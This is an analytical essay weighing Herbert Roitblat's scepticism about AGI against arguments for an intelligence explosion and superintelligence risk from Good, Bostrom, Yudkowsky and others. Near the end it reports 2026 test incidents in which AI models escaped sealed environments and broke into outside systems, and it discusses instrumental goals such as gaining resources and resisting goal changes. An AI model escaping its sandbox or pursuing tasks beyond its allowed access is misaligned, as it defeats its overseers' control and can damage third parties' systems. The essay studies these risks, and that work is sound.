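Roitblat does not say what result would persuade him. In 2024 he listed features that machine understanding might have, such as representing objects and causes, but he warned against using them as tests, because a model might meet them without understanding. His view that models only paraphrase their training text is no easier to test, because he can explain any success as paraphrase unless he says in advance which problems have no pattern to paraphrase. He did make a testable prediction that models could not solve insight problems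 without known answers, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 counted against it.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It notes that Jensen Huang, whose definition of AGI Roitblat had mocked in 2024, specified no definition or test when he announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". It also describes a proposal by Gary Marcus, another sceptic, and Miles Brundage, who chose ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Roitblat would presumably reject this as another set of benchmarks. But Marcus and Brundage committed in advance to what would count as evidence, and Roitblat could do the same by naming a problem that no model could solve by paraphrasing its training text.

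## Why he rejects runaway superintelligence, and the replies

Roitblat is confident that machines will not run out of control because of how he thinks they solve problems. One chapter of his book is titled "The coming robopocalypse?", and in his 2025 paper he cites I.J. Good as the likely originator of the idea of the singularity. He does not cite Kurzweil or Bostrom in the paper, so readers have to infer his answers to them from his premises. The replies to Roitblat are also indirect, since they come from people who were making their own case or answering other sceptics.

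### Good's argument

Good argued in 1965 that if people built a machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The better machine could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first of these machines "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The passage appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*

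Good's argument supports a first improvement better than it supports an intelligence explosion. The first machine is the best that people could design, so a machine that designs better than people should be able to improve on itself. But Good gave no reason why later improvements should be as large as the first, and a series of shrinking improvements could level off.

Good's argument also assumes the machine has already been built. Roitblat mostly attacks this assumption and writes much less about what would happen if someone did build the machine.

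### Designing an intelligence

Roitblat argues that building a general intelligence is itself an ill-structured problem. Its designers have no list of possible moves to work through, because a general intelligence has to create such lists for itself. They also have no measure of how close they are to succeeding. He criticises Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's definition of intelligence as maximizing "a certain quantity" because it does not explain where the quantity comes from.

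A machine trying to increase its own intelligence would face the same difficulty. It could raise its score on a test, but Roitblat thinks no test measures general intelligence. He also thinks current machines cannot find a new way to represent a problem. They might tune the design people gave them, as a chess program might search its tree of moves more efficiently, but they would not replace that design with a better one. If he is right, the self-improvement Good described would not begin.

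In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described another way for AI progress to speed up. AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as writing code, running experiments and comparing designs. Developers can automate these jobs with specialized programs, and each advance can make the next one easier. AI could then improve faster and faster without any single machine that was generally intelligent or working to improve itself.

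Drexler's account partly supports Roitblat, because it implies that a single runaway machine is less likely. But it also implies that progress could be fast without general intelligence, since people could keep supplying the insights while machines did everything else.

According to *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, a machine that could only run a household would not set off a full intelligence explosion. It would have to be able to work in an AI research laboratory. Until then there would be "just growth as usual", because the speed and depth of human thought would limit the pace. Roitblat could accept all of this. He disagrees about how much of the research machines can take over.

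### How much AI research machines can do

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering but wrote two weak papers, because they judged their own results badly. The sample is small, but it suggests that machines are much better at carrying out AI research than at directing it.

Suppose machines do a fraction *f* of the research instantly, people do the rest at their usual speed, and the two can't work at the same time. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast if machines do half the work and ten times as fast if they do 90%. As long as people need a tenth of the original time to find and frame the problems, research can't speed up more than tenfold.

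This is a better argument against an explosion than the ones Roitblat gives, but it is not very reassuring, because a decade of research would take only a year at ten times the pace.

### Faster computers

Roitblat doubts that more computing power will supply what AI lacks. In his emails to TechTalks, he discussed several ways to improve AI, including larger networks, systems that combine networks with explicit rules, and networks that learn without labelled examples. He thought the newer methods would produce "more powerful problem solvers (for path problems)", but that they would still search a space that people had laid out. In 2025 he added an example from physics. Anyone who has passed high school algebra can solve *E* = *mc*², but to write the equation Einstein had to see mass and energy in a new way, and a faster calculator would not have helped him do that.

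This also responds to Kurzweil, who bases his forecast largely on the exponential growth of computing power. In a passage quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, Kurzweil asks what 1,000 scientists could accomplish if each were 1,000 times more intelligent than today's scientists and worked 1,000 times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them. Eventually, he writes, an hour would bring a century of progress. A century has about 877,000 hours, so if speed alone accounted for that progress, they would have to think nearly a million times faster than people do.

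Roitblat could reply that Kurzweil's calculation starts with artificial scientists, which nobody knows how to build. A graph of computing power does not show when someone will have the idea needed to build them.

Speed would matter a great deal once such machines existed, however. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and machines as good as human engineers take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The times add up to

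2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which point the speed would be infinite. Physical limits would stop the process well before that, and factories and experiments would not speed up along with the designers. But the argument shows that machines would not need to be better than human engineers to bring about very fast change.

Roitblat's discussion of insight strengthens the argument from speed. His 2024 essay quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who spent fifteen days trying combinations of ideas without success. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had solved the problem. Roitblat points out that there are too many combinations to try at random, so Poincaré was either repeatedly very lucky or had some unknown way of picking out the promising ones. Roitblat suggests that "some kind of diffusion method" might do this.

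If a computer can run such a method, a faster computer can run it faster. A machine that could try a thousand ways of looking at the sock problem in ten minutes might well find the right one, whereas ten more minutes of calculating with the ratio of black to brown socks would bring nobody closer to the answer.

### Takeoff and returns

Bostrom calls the rise from human-level intelligence to superintelligence a "takeoff". Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of his book, gives days, hours or even seconds as possible lengths. Bostrom also considered slower takeoffs, and he described the speed with a formula:

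d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is how much skilled effort goes into improving it, and *R*, which he calls "recalcitrance", is how hard it is to improve. If the system does its own design work, *O* grows in proportion to *I*. Intelligence then grows exponentially if *R* stays constant. If *R* also grows in proportion to *I*, it cancels the growth in *O*, and intelligence rises only at a steady rate.

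In these terms, Roitblat believes that current machines contribute very little to *O*, and that *R* is enormous whenever a necessary insight is missing. The agents' two weak papers give some support to the first belief, although the agents did all the engineering. The second belief is about the period before AGI, so it does not settle how hard a machine would be to improve once people had found the insight.

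Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the central issue is the return on self-improvement. Suppose each gain in ability lets a machine make a further gain *k* times as large. As a multiple of the first gain, the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, or 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than one. If *k* is 0.5, the total levels off at twice the first gain. If *k* is one or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it.

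Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. Natural selection made our ancestors more intelligent over a few million years, and he sees no sign that each increase was much harder to achieve than the last. This example is awkward for Roitblat, because natural selection produced general intelligence without any insight. But it needed an enormous amount of time, and its designs were tested on living animals in the real world, so the example doesn't show that a computer could do the same in a few years.

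François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, drew the opposite conclusion from the history of science. He argued in a 2017 essay that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it had advanced at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists grew exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title. He replied that more and faster minds would still speed up discovery.

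Neither history involves machines that design machines, so neither gives a value for *k*. Yudkowsky has asked people on all sides to write down the returns they expect, so that others can check them against the past. Roitblat has not done this, and without an estimate he has no strong argument that an AGI would stay near human level.

### Control and goals

Roitblat also argues that models which depend so heavily on people cannot escape human control. For a similar view, he cites a 2024 paper by Sheng Lu and colleagues, who argued that language models only follow instructions and cannot master new skills without them.

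Bostrom's worry applies even to a machine that obeys. He claims that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a trivial one such as making as many paperclips as possible. He also claims that most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources, keep running and prevent anyone from changing its goal. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made the same point about resources in a 2015 article quoted by Mind Matters (2019), writing that an AI system with any goal "could always use more data centers or computing ...".

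Roitblat could reply that a machine does not choose what to maximize, because people have to specify it. But Bostrom sees the danger in that specification. People may get the goal slightly wrong, and a capable machine will then pursue what they wrote instead of what they meant, so setting the goal does not guarantee control over how the machine pursues it.

In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) defended this argument against another sceptic, Michael Shermer, who had said that a computer without feelings would not want to harm anyone. Torres replied that builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants, and that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle needs no feelings to wreck a city. This answers Shermer well but is weaker against Roitblat, who does not rely on feelings. People can stop a bulldozer, though not a machine as far beyond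 them as they are beyond ants, and Roitblat denies that anyone is close to building such a machine.

A machine can be dangerous without being so far ahead, though. Roitblat grants that machines will probably outperform people at problems that require only analysis, such as chess. People supplied the idea of treating the game as a tree of moves, and faster computers used it to beat the best human players. Finding a weakness in software also has a definite goal and a clear test of success. A machine that was very good at this could do a lot of damage even if it could not frame a problem of its own.

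Bostrom's argument also has a gap. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book and related work, Goertzel (2015) accepted that the case for existential risk had some logical basis. But he thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often treated possible disasters as if they had shown them to be likely. A machine could have a reason to gain resources without being able to gain them. The risk also depends on whether a machine pursues one goal relentlessly, and people may be able to build capable machines that do not.

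Security tests in 2026 provided some evidence about control. According to Riemer and Peter, OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests, and judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Roitblat could read these incidents as machine stupidity and human error. People set the tasks, and in Anthropic's cases they also told the models they were in a simulation and connected them to the internet by mistake. Someone who worries about AI could answer that the models went where nobody wanted them to while pursuing goals people had given them, much as Bostrom feared.

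Both readings fit the facts, but Roitblat's claim that dependent machines "cannot escape control" is too broad. It is false if it means that such machines will stay within the limits their operators intended. It may still be true that they cannot keep running once people decide to shut them down, but these incidents did not test that.

### A small step at an unknown time

Roitblat's view of timing creates another problem for his confidence. If the missing insights are as unpredictable as he says, and AGI may be "only a small step" away once they come, people might get very little warning. He also says there may be no half-working versions along the way. Neither a long period without progress nor the failures of current machines would then show that AGI was far off.

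Bostrom considered a similar case in *Superintelligence*, in which programmers lack one key insight for a long time while everything else a machine needs keeps improving. When the insight comes, the machine might jump from below the human level to far above it. Bostrom uses this case to explain how a takeoff could be fast, whereas Roitblat uses the idea of a missing insight to argue that today's steady progress does not lead to AGI.

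We can put a rough number on this uncertainty. Suppose AGI needs just one more insight, and all we know about its timing is that AI research has not produced it in the 70 years since 1956. If we assume a constant rate of discovery and initially treat every rate as equally likely, the chance of finding the insight in the next *T* years is *T*/(70 + *T*). For the next ten years, that is 10/80, or about 12%.

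The assumptions are crude. The chance would be lower if AGI needs several insights, and higher if the growing number of researchers and machines speeds up discovery. But someone who considers the timing unpredictable would find it hard to justify a chance close to zero, and Roitblat needs a chance about that low to call fears of an imminent singularity "completely unfounded". His 2025 claim is easier to defend because he limits it to the current class of models.

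### Stupidity, misuse and credulity

Roitblat does think AI is risky, because people believe computers can do things they cannot. A chatbot's mistake about feathers and lead is harmless, but a similar mistake about the dose of a drug could kill someone who trusted the answer. People can also deliberately misuse a stupid machine, for example to produce false claims that deceive others.

These dangers are real and require no breakthrough. But Roitblat contrasts them with the dangers of intelligence, as if a machine could pose only one kind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors do not by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. One machine could therefore pose both kinds of danger, for example by being brilliant at breaking into computers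 but bad at judging whether it should.

Roitblat's views on regulation follow from his account of risk. In the essay adapted from his book, he observes that people call for regulation for two opposite reasons. Some think AI is too stupid to trust, as with face recognition, and others think it will soon be too intelligent. He does not reject regulation, but he wants it based on a realistic view of what computers can do now and might be able to do later.

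As Goertzel summarises it, Bostrom's view implies that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps allow only a small group of approved researchers to develop it. Roitblat's most immediate proposal is to study anthropogenic debt, and he expects the results to strongly affect public fear, regulation and investment. Such a study could be useful whoever is right about superintelligence, because it would show which parts of the work still need a person and how quickly that is changing.

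Roitblat's own account of the risks gives a reason to support the shutdown requirement in the vetoed California bill. Even if machines cannot escape control, people still need to be able to stop one that is merely stupid, especially if it is connected to other people's computers.
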